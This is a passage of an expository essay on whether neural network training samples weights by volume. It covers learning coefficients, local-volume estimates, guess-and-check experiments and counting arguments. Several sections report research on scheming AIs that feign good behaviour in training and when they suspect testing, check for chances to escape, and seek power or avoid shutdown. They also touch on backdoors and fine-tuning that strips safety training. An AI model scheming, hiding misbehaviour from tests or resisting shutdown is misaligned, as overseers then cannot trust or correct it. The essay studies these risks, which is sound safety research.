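The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. For x² + y², dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100, so λ is 1. For x², it divides the area by 10, so λ is ½. For x²y², λ is also ½, but m is 2, and the logarithm slows the decrease to a factor of about 7. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) lists the way volume scales with ε as one of several equivalent definitions of the learning coefficient.

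*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ and m using the function ζ(z) = ∫K(w)^z dw, where K is the loss minus its minimum. The largest z at which ζ becomes infinite is −λ, and m is the order of that pole. For K = x², the integral over the square is 4/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −½, so λ = ½. For K = x²y², it is 4/(2z + 1)², which has its pole at the same z, but m = 2 because the denominator is squared.

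Unlike volume, λ and m do not depend on the choice of coordinates. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states this for analytic changes of coordinates, which multiply the integrand by a smooth positive factor and do not move the pole. Rescaling the ten-unit network therefore multiplies its local volume by 10²⁷ without changing λ.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a minimum, as x² + y² does, λ is half the number of weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls such models regular and explains that λ can be smaller in singular models, whose low-loss regions have more volume. In a regular model with a million weights, λ is 500,000, so dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 10^1,000,000. If a singular model of the same size has λ = 50,000, the same change in ε divides the volume by 10^100,000.

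A smaller λ guarantees more volume only when ε is small enough. Suppose one region has volume ε and another has volume 0.001√ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the first is ten times as large as the second, but at ε = 10⁻⁸ it is only a tenth as large. Comparing learning coefficients alone could therefore misidentify which region is larger at the loss where training stops.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on n training examples. According to the theory, if two regions fit the data equally well and have the same m, the one with the smaller λ ends up more probable by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and λ values of 20 and 25, the factor is about 10²⁰. To make up for this, the region with λ = 25 needs an average loss that is lower by at least 0.0046 nats per example. A Bayesian learner can therefore give more probability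 to weights that fit slightly worse but have more volume around them.

Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained network with density proportional to exp(−t × loss), where t = n/log n. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the estimate as t times the average rise in loss. For the loss x², the average rise is 1/(2t), so the estimate is ½, which is the correct λ.

### Estimating the volume around one network

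Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself at a fixed threshold. Their local volume is the size of the region of weights reachable in a straight line from a trained network before its predictions change by more than a set amount, such as the 0.01 nats in their Pythia estimate.

A binary search along each of many random directions finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the threshold. For a network with n weights, the volume is the average of rⁿ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The average over a sample of directions gives an unbiased estimate, but in practice the estimate is almost equal to its largest term. With a million weights, a direction that reaches 1 per cent further than another contributes 10^4,321 times as much.

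A long, thin region shows why the estimate is usually too small. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half the axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction has a component along every axis, so it typically leaves the region through one of the narrow sides, at a distance of about 1.4. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude. Sampling a few thousand more directions does not help.

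Large overestimates are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative, unbiased estimate exceeds the true value by a factor of k with probability at most 1/k, so the chance of overshooting by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the simple estimate is effectively a lower bound, and that the larger of two such estimates is almost always better.

Their correction samples long directions more often, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Dividing the ellipsoid's long axes by 100 before sampling turns it into a ball, so every direction gives the exact answer once we correct for the change in volume. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose stretch the samples using the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam already records. Weights with small gradients can usually change a lot without much effect. On a network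 with 4,810 weights, this worked much better than uniform sampling. Surprisingly, a correction based on the full matrix of second derivatives hardly helped.

They also measure the region by its probability under the initial distribution, because its ordinary volume can be infinite. In their test with handwritten digits, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value.

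The estimated probability for Pythia 31M corresponds to nearly 40 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 16 bits each takes less than half as many, so the figure is a poor measure of how much information the trained network contains. The true local volume may be much larger than the estimate, or the trained weights may lie far from where the initial distribution puts most of its probability.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, one with an ordinary loss and the other with an extra term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second did worse on new images and ended with a smaller local volume. The volumes differed even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually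 help detect backdoors or scheming, but they have not tested this.

Which of the two networks had the larger volume depended on the point in training. For much of training it was the network with the extra term, probably because that term slowed its learning. Its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps. In Pythia, local volume dropped quickly at first and then decreased smoothly as the model learned more. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has learned a simpler rule or that it has learned less.

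Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold and found that, over a wide range, the volume was proportional to the threshold raised to the power of half the number of weights, as in a regular model. Estimates of λ from the training loss are lower than half the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may arise because requiring similar predictions is stricter than requiring low loss, or because the Gaussian distribution cuts off very flat directions.

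### Does training sample by volume?

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw weights at random until a network gets every training example right, then see how well it does on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this method guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. With very few training examples, guess-and-check and another gradient-free search method both produced networks about as accurate on new data as those trained by SGD.

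Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. They trained 2,000 small networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 per cent. But such large starting weights make the loss tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so SGD almost stops learning. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

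In this experiment, a typical network that fits the data gets about 17 per cent of new images wrong, compared with about 4 per cent for a network trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but almost all of them improved on new images. Networks that generalize as well as those trained by SGD must therefore fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

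Their results on network size are more mixed. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, so SGD was responsible for the improvement. Deeper networks did no better or worse with SGD and consistently worse with guess-and-check, which suggests the architecture was responsible.

All this evidence comes from tiny datasets because guess-and-check is slow. A network that labels images at random gets all 16 of 16 two-way choices right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and all 32 of 32 right once in 4.3 billion. For larger datasets, researchers have to estimate the volumes indirectly.

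Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with an approximation to random sampling that is exact for infinitely wide networks. A million times, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units until it classified all of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly as odd or even, then recorded how it labelled 100 new digits. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label these 100 digits, but a few tens of them made up 90 per cent of the results, and the same few were the most common under random sampling. The probabilities of these labellings under SGD and under random sampling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling.

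This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out rare exceptions. The labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96 per cent of the random draws and 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs. The other 2.3 per cent of SGD runs gave labellings that never appeared in a million random draws. This hardly matters for average accuracy, but it could matter for safety if the rare results include the dangerous ones.

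Physicists can estimate how common very rare states are by using a simulation that favours the kinds of state it has visited least. The size of the correction needed to do this is used to calculate how common each kind is. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this type to the possible weight settings of networks with large training sets. At low training loss, the most common networks often generalized at least as well as those trained by SGD. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

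Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the earlier studies disagreed because their datasets differed in size. They studied image classifiers whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so the volume is simply a number of weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights. These are its accuracies on new handwritten digits when the network gets every training image right:

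| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues compared training with random sampling in twelve settings, using three architectures, two datasets and two training methods. The advantage of training over random sampling shrank in all twelve as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, and shrank again in eight of them between 300 and 600. They conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume explains more as data accumulate.

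How much the gap closes depends on how we measure it. In the table, full-batch gradient descent leads random sampling by 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. But random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For the same network on pictures of clothing, the error ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. These results don't show that the difference would disappear with enough data. Nobody has counted weight settings in this way for a large language model.

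Fan and colleagues tested a related prediction, that training finds the largest of the available minima. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume of the region around each one where the loss on a small dataset stays below 0.1. In image classification, networks trained on more data also fitted the small dataset and did much better on new images, but they had smaller volumes than networks trained only on the small dataset. One type of network classified 97.7 per cent of new images correctly when trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits, compared with 67.5 per cent when trained on 60. So volume helps to explain which network training finds, but in these experiments a larger volume did not mean better performance on new images.

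Adding data reduces the volume of nearly every minimum, and poor solutions shrink fastest. For the same type of network, the farthest that Fan and colleagues could move the weights fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in data. In a network with 100,000 weights, a drop of that size would reduce the volume by more than 18,000 orders of magnitude.

The prediction failed in some other tasks. In modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, the network that training found sometimes had a smaller local volume than others that fitted the same data. Local volume is the size of the single region around a network, whereas the hypothesis is about the total volume of all regions of a given kind. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can have more total volume than one large region. Measuring the regions around one safe and one unsafe network therefore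 does not show which kind fills more of weight space.

Training can also stop before it reaches the kind of network with the most volume. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorize their examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorizing stage to a liquid that cools too fast to form a crystal. Networks that follow the rule have more volume, but gradient descent gets stuck among those that have only memorized. If a run ended before the network learned the rule, the volume hypothesis would predict the wrong result.

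### Which volumes matter for safety

If training did sample by volume, the odds of a safe network would be

(volume of safe weights that fit the training data) / (volume of unsafe weights that fit the training data),

with both volumes measured under the initial distribution. The size of the whole safe set does not appear in this ratio.

The dosing network provides a test of this prediction. In the earlier case with a single training example, output ½ at x = 1, a perfect fit is unsafe if b is above 1. If the starting values of w and b are drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2, 28.6 per cent of the perfect fits inside that square of values are unsafe, so the volume hypothesis predicts an unsafe network the same proportion of the time. Gradient descent produces an unsafe network 19.5 per cent of the time.

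If w and b instead start from independent Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prediction is exact. Random sampling and gradient descent both give an unsafe network 14.4 per cent of the time. The two rates match because training changes only w + b, which is independent of b − w for these Gaussians. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on the initial distribution.

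Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from the effect of the optimizer. When the trained weights have a density relative to the initial distribution, the odds of a safe network equal the volume ratio multiplied by a density ratio. The density ratio measures how much more training favours an average safe weight setting than an average unsafe one. If safe fits have a thousandth of the volume of unsafe fits but training favours them tenfold, the odds are 1 to 100. A weak form of the volume hypothesis requires only that the volume ratio have the larger effect. But when Peleg and Hein compared SGD with random sampling, the density ratio was large enough to cut the error rate by more than three-quarters. Nobody has measured the density ratio for a safety property of a large model.

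Under the volume hypothesis, safe networks could be easy to find even if they are extremely rare. Suppose they make up a share p of the initial distribution and fit every training example, while each unsafe network fails on at least 1 per cent of prompts like those in training. Each new example then removes at least 1 per cent of the remaining unsafe volume on average. If p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 229,000 examples are enough to make the safe and unsafe volumes equal, and about 460 more make 99 per cent of the remaining volume safe. Pakman and colleagues describe the general principle that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

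The calculation assumes that every unsafe network fails often enough to be detected in training. A set of networks that each misbehave on one prompt in a billion would lose almost none of its volume, since 229,000 examples would include a failure only about once in 4,400 tries. A set of networks that misbehave only in situations that never occur in training would lose none. Among networks that do well in training, the most important comparison is therefore between the volume of those that would also be safe in later situations and the volume of those that would not.

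We don't know which of these two kinds has more volume. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiment, the network that had learned to make mistakes on particular images had less volume. This suggests that hidden misbehaviour reduces a network's volume when it is an exception added to a simpler rule. But the unsafe rule may be the simpler one. If a model is trained only on examples where pleasing the user and telling the truth require the same answer, both rules fit the data, and the truthful rule need not have more volume.

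Fan and colleagues' experiment with networks trained on 60 digits gives reason to worry about the second possibility, because the largest region that fitted so little data was full of poor solutions. Even with billions of examples of ordinary situations, a model's training data may be just as sparse for unusual and dangerous ones. Adding examples of those situations would rule out unsafe networks and make the remaining volume a better guide to what training will find.

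## What justifies the measure behind a counting argument?

To make a counting argument is to infer that training will probably produce a certain kind of network because most possible networks, or most possible goals, are of that kind. With infinitely many possibilities, "most" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure. The inference works only if that measure roughly matches how likely training is to produce each kind. Researchers have argued about this mainly in connection with scheming.

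### Counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that understands its training process and aims for high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He considers a model somewhat better than human level, trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, lengthy tasks. If the model has coherent goals and understands its situation, he puts the probability that it is scheming at about 25 per cent.

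What he calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. To score well in training, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals gives it a reason to score well now.
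3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

The second step assumes that scoring well is a good way to gain power, which Carlsmith thinks is open to doubt. For example, training might keep changing a schemer's goal no matter how well the schemer scores.

Carlsmith also has reservations about the last step, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he will eat it even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Engineers build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. In a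 footnote, Carlsmith adds that "count" is a loose word here, because the space of goals seems to be infinite and needs a measure.

The 100 steps help only if the training signal differs between schemers and non-schemers. Carlsmith expects it to differ because schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is time to escape, which may lower their performance.

He gives most weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training will avoid it. He admits that this is unprincipled, but the count still matters to him, because he wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model scores well in order to get the lab's staff a raise.

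### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions memorize than generalize, so by the counting argument's reasoning, training should produce networks that memorize, but trained networks usually generalize.

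Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions answer all the training problems correctly. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets half of the remaining problems right, but training finds a network that generalizes. Weight space also contains networks that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some close to well-trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data.

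The parody refutes any argument that treats training as a uniform draw over functions. It is much weaker against a draw over weights, because simple functions take up far more of weight space than complicated ones. For example, the networks that Peleg and Hein found by randomly sampling weights did much better than chance on new images. Alexander Turner, another critic of counting arguments, thinks a repaired argument would have to compare the volume of weights that lead to scheming with the volume of weights that don't. That is much harder than counting functions, and nobody has done it.

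Belrose and Pope blame both the original argument and the parody on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the possible outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. They argue that it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would wrongly predict that dice often balance on a corner. And if we applied it to whether an event happens, we would give every event a probability of 50 per cent.

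In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith asks what we should do instead of counting when we know very little. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. It would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have misled us, but that doesn't make a Chinese meal unlikely. Carlsmith argues that, similarly, the fact that training doesn't overfit leaves open whether it favours schemers.

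Ignorance doesn't justify confidence that a model is not scheming, but it doesn't determine a probability of scheming either. For example, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 per cent if we treat each restaurant as equally likely, and 33 per cent if we treat each cuisine as equally likely.

Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. To justify a probability that low, they need evidence that training works against schemers, as well as a refutation of the argument for scheming. They briefly offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. A schemer, by contrast, has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith agrees that evidence of this kind, if it holds up, matters much more than any count.

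A defender of the principle of indifference could follow the philosopher Michael Huemer and apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Counting goals would then be legitimate if goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope deny that goals explain behaviour, because they think talk of an AI's goals is a way of summarizing its behaviour. Carlsmith replies that people do buy tickets to New York because they want to go there. But even if an AI's goals explain its behaviour, the starting weights and the training data explain its goals, so under Huemer's rule we would count starting weights instead.

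### Counting bit strings

Evan Hubinger, whose version of the counting argument Carlsmith cites, objected in the same comments that functions are the wrong things to count. He counts infinite strings of bits instead. If a computer reads its program from an endless tape of random bits, a program of k bits runs whenever the first k bits of the tape match it, so it runs on a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all tapes.

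Memorizing is rare under a measure that gives each program of n bits a share of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a program that fits a straight line to some data needs 100 bits, while a program that memorizes the data needs 200 bits plus another 50 to specify its answers on new inputs. There are 2⁵⁰ such memorizing programs, each with a share of 2⁻²⁵⁰, so together they have 2⁻²⁰⁰. The straight-line program has 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 2¹⁰⁰ times as much.

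The same method can favour schemers. Suppose an aligned goal takes 50 bits to specify, while a schemer takes 40 bits to specify that it has some long-term goal and 30 more to specify which one. Any particular schemer is then about a million times rarer than the aligned program. But there are 2³⁰ schemers, and their combined share is 2⁻⁴⁰, or 1,024 times that of the aligned program. Hubinger's argument therefore avoids the parody, since it assumes only that "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits to specify than the aligned goal.

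Fair coin tosses give every infinite bitstring the same probability, zero, and the preference for short programs follows from them, as Hubinger pointed out. So Nora Belrose was not quite right when she replied that "indifference over infinite bitstrings" is a misnomer because no probability measure can give every infinite string the same probability. Her more serious objection is that she sees no reason to expect reasoning about these programs to carry over to neural networks.

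The result also depends on the choice of machine. On a machine where the aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify, the aligned program would be 1,024 times as common as all the schemers together. Hubinger acknowledges that this choice is open and that real training is not biased only towards simplicity. He values the formalism mainly as a check against mistakes in reasoning.

Carlsmith's treatment of simplicity shows that its importance depends on how training selects models. Suppose a model already has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. Picking out one of them takes about 50 bits, so he estimates that specifying an aligned goal takes at most 50 more parameters than specifying a schemer's goal. If training selects for reward, this difference is trivial, because 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly affect performance. But if training sampled programs by measure, as in drawing them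 from Hubinger's tape, a difference of 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

### Random chords

Joseph Bertrand showed in the nineteenth century that "at random" can have several meanings even in simple geometry. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen.

- If we choose the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the opposite corners.
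- If we choose a direction and then the chord's distance from the centre uniformly, the probability is 1/2, because a chord is longer than the side when it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly in the disc, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in a disc of half the radius.

The dosing network f(x) = wx + b has the same problem. If w and b are uniform between −2 and 2, 62.5 per cent of the networks keep every dose at or below 1 for x between 0 and 1. If we instead choose the doses at x = 0 and x = 1 uniformly between −2 and 2, the share is 56.25 per cent. If we choose the highest dose uniformly between −2 and 2, the share is 75 per cent.

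Defenders of counting arguments reply that the choice of measure hardly matters, because goals that are good for people are rare under any reasonable measure. To make them common, we would have to build a lot of specific information about human values into the measure. This is a better argument than a bare appeal to indifference, and it may well hold for goals before training. But training adds specific information, and engineers routinely use it to produce networks that are also rare under any simple measure, such as those that recognize speech or follow instructions in several languages.

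Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. Evolution still made legs common among intelligent animals, because selection favoured them. We don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that favours concern for people as reliably, and we can't infer it from the size of the space of possibilities.

### "Most" as most permutations

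Two papers about power-seeking define "most" without choosing a distribution over goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers agents that choose the best possible actions for a given reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to agents that need not be optimal.

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can choose between a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, which together form an orbit. Death has the highest utility in two of the assignments and a fruit has the highest in four, so staying alive is best in twice as many assignments as dying. Any three different numbers give the same split. If an agent had 99 possible outcomes besides being shut down, and all 100 had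 different utilities, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments in each orbit.

The general theorem applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. Suppose that whenever the procedure chooses A over B, we can rearrange the parameter in n different ways that make it choose B, and these rearrangements never coincide. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameter values that lead to B as values that lead to A.

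Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable. An agent that picks outcomes at random satisfies a simpler version of the condition. So does an agent that chooses death only when its parameter, a number from 1 to 6, equals 1, but an agent that always chooses death does not.

Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with one possible future scores 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two futures scores 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two draws. An action seeks power if it leads to states with higher scores. The scores depend on the distribution of rewards, but the papers again make their claims about most permutations of that distribution.

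These theorems explain why so many different goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. They avoid choosing a measure over the infinite set of reward functions by comparing only the members of each orbit. But they don't show how probable power-seeking is. If all six assignments are equally likely, Pac-Man has a reason to survive two-thirds of the time. The theorem still holds if the designer always gives death the highest utility, but then Pac-Man never has a reason to survive.

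Training doesn't sample orbits evenly. Engineers choose rewards for a purpose, and most permutations of "win the game" reward arbitrary arrangements of the screen that nobody would ask for. This doesn't necessarily make power-seeking less likely, because the rewards engineers choose usually favour finishing a task, and an agent that is switched off cannot finish it. Retargetability is also encouraging in one way, because if changing a parameter changes what an agent does, engineers can use that parameter to steer it.

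The argument also has a gap between rewards and trained networks. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network's weights during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward afterwards. Turner has since dismissed both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

### "Most" in the sense of category

Baire category doesn't require a measure, so it might seem to avoid the problem too. The philosopher Gordon Belot used it in 2013 to criticize Bayesian accounts of rationality. He targeted theorems implying that Bayesians must be certain their beliefs will converge to the truth with enough evidence.

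Suppose a Bayesian watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it contains only finitely many 1s. She gives half her credence to fair coin tosses and half to sequences that start with a random string and continue with 0s forever. The probability of a starting string's length halves with each extra bit. A run of 0s as long as everything before it raises her credence in "finitely many 1s" above ½, and the next 1 lowers it almost to zero.

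Whatever she has seen so far, such a run could come next, followed by a 1. By the same argument as for the digits of decimals, the sequences in which this happens infinitely often form a residual set. All of them contain infinitely many 1s, yet her credence in the false hypothesis keeps rising above ½. She is still certain in advance that she will not see one of these sequences. Belot regards this certainty as a kind of arrogance that Bayesianism requires.

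Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that most of the worry disappears if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. In 2016 Adam Elga pointed out that the theorems assume countable additivity. This rule says that if infinitely many events can be listed in order and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who rejects this rule is free to doubt that her beliefs will converge.

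Jessica Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues argued in 2018 that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a residual set of sequences, the share of 1s swings forever between almost 0 and almost 1. Anyone who took category as a guide to what is likely would have to expect a coin to behave this way. But if the tosses in the example above are fair, the chance that a sufficiently long run of 0s ever begins after the first ten tosses is below 0.2 per cent.

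Their reply shows why category cannot replace a measure in a counting argument, though it doesn't show that Bayesians should be certain of converging. Prevalence can't replace a measure either, because every probability measure on function space gives probability one to some shy set, as Stinchcombe showed.

### Symmetries of the process

One good reason to treat two possibilities as equally likely is that the process producing them is symmetric between them. Relabelling the faces of a well-made die changes nothing about how it falls. The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this idea to Bertrand's problem in 1973. If someone throws long straws at the floor from far away, the distribution of chords should stay the same when we move the circle slightly. Of the three methods, only choosing the distance from the centre uniformly gives such a distribution, so the answer for straws is 1/2.

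Neural networks also have symmetries. With the usual random starting weights, training is exactly as likely to produce a network as to produce the same network with two hidden units swapped. But both versions compute the same function, so this symmetry cannot relate a safe network to an unsafe one.

A symmetry between inputs can justify the measure. Suppose a dosing network adds up the readings of ten sensors, each multiplied by a weight. The sensors always agree in training, so gradient descent changes all ten weights by the same amount, but later only one sensor will stay reliable. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, that sensor has a one in ten chance of ending up with the largest weight. Counting gives the right answer here, and the answer is worrying because the network will usually give the most weight to a sensor that becomes unreliable.

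The answer changes if one sensor reports in units that double its readings. If training starts from weights of zero, that sensor ends up contributing 4/13 of the output, or 31 per cent, and each of the others about 8 per cent. Training no longer treats the ten sensors alike. Telling the truth and pleasing the user may also call for the same answers throughout a model's training data, but nobody has shown that training treats them symmetrically.

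### Volume in a gas and in training

Statistical mechanics relies on counting arguments that work very well. If each of 100 gas molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Physicists call the evenly spread states typical because they fill almost all the volume of the space of possible positions and momenta.

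Liouville's theorem is one reason for using volume here. As the molecules move, any region of this space changes shape but keeps its volume, so a uniform distribution over states of the same energy stays uniform. Other distributions can also stay unchanged, such as one that puts all its probability on a state of perfect rest. A system is ergodic if the states of a given energy can't be divided into two regions of positive volume that the system never moves between. For an ergodic system, the uniform distribution is the only unchanging one with a density. Mathematicians have proved ergodicity for only a few realistic systems.

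Typicality in a gas is also insensitive to the exact choice of measure. Under any distribution whose density never exceeds a billion times the uniform density, the probability of finding all 100 molecules on the left is below 10⁻²¹. The reply that good goals are rare under any reasonable measure is an argument of this kind.

Gradient descent has no counterpart to Liouville's theorem, because it doesn't generally preserve volume in weight space. When the dosing network learned the line ½x, each step multiplied areas in the space of its two weights by ¼, so thirty steps raised the density of the weights by a factor of about 10¹⁸. For a million independent copies trained side by side, the factor would be about 10^18,000,000. We therefore can't infer anything about rarity at the end of training from a rarity of one in 10^1,000,000 at the start.

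Requiring invariance under training leads to different measures. In continuous-time gradient descent, the loss falls wherever the gradient isn't zero, so any invariant probability distribution puts all its probability on points where the gradient is zero. With SGD, the invariant distribution can be the Cantor distribution, as in the earlier one-weight network.

Volume would be the right measure for one kind of training, gradient descent with very small steps and added random noise of equal strength in every direction. If this training runs for long enough and the weights cannot drift off to infinity, their probability density approaches a multiple of exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and T measures the strength of the noise. Weights with equal loss then have equal density, so volume determines how often each kind of low-loss network appears. But the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions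 than in others, and real runs stop before the density reaches this limit, so the volume hypothesis needs experimental tests.

### Starting from the process

The correct measure for predicting training is the distribution of trained weights, which we get by drawing starting weights from the initial distribution and applying the training map. This measure needs no principle of indifference, but it is difficult to work out.

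In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments for AI doom with creationist arguments that evolution could never have found a working protein. Creationists calculate the probability that a whole protein assembles in a single random draw, and get results such as one in 10⁷⁷. Evolution instead keeps what works and modifies it. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could fairly easily get one from the other. Gyges argues that AI developers also work from what they already have, including data people produced and earlier models they can study.

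This is a good objection to treating training as a random draw, but it doesn't show that the result will be good for people. Evolution selects for whatever reproduces, and gradient descent selects for whatever lowers the loss. Gyges agrees that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, mentioned in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, shows how much the data can matter. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, not to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would have fitted the new episodes equally well.

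The experimenters could move the coin to see which rule the agent had learned. There may be no equally simple test for scheming, because a schemer would try to behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Training many models and counting the ones that misbehave could therefore underestimate how often training produces schemers.

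## How safe are the weights that training reaches?

Trained networks often pass safety tests and then fail after a small, well-chosen change to their inputs or weights. In the cases theorists understand best, this happens because of how training selects weights, not because safe weights are rare. Language models stay safe under fairly large random changes to their weights, but modest fine-tuning can remove their safety training.

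### Robustness in random networks

The best-studied property is robustness to small changes in the input. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which outputs yes or no according to the sign of w·x. The distance from x to the nearest input with the opposite output is |w·x|/‖w‖. Suppose x is an image of 784 pixels, scaled to length 28 so that a typical pixel value has magnitude about 1, and the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero. The distance is less than 1 for about 68 per cent of such draws. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel by only 0.036.

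Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that most random ReLU networks are vulnerable to small adversarial changes in their input. Their theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any nonzero input x with d coordinates, some change of length about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that tends to one as d grows.

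The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. If x has length √d, the output is unlikely to exceed about √(log d). The slope of the output with respect to the input stays above a fixed positive number throughout a ball around x. Moving the input a distance of order √(log d) in the steepest direction therefore takes the output through zero.

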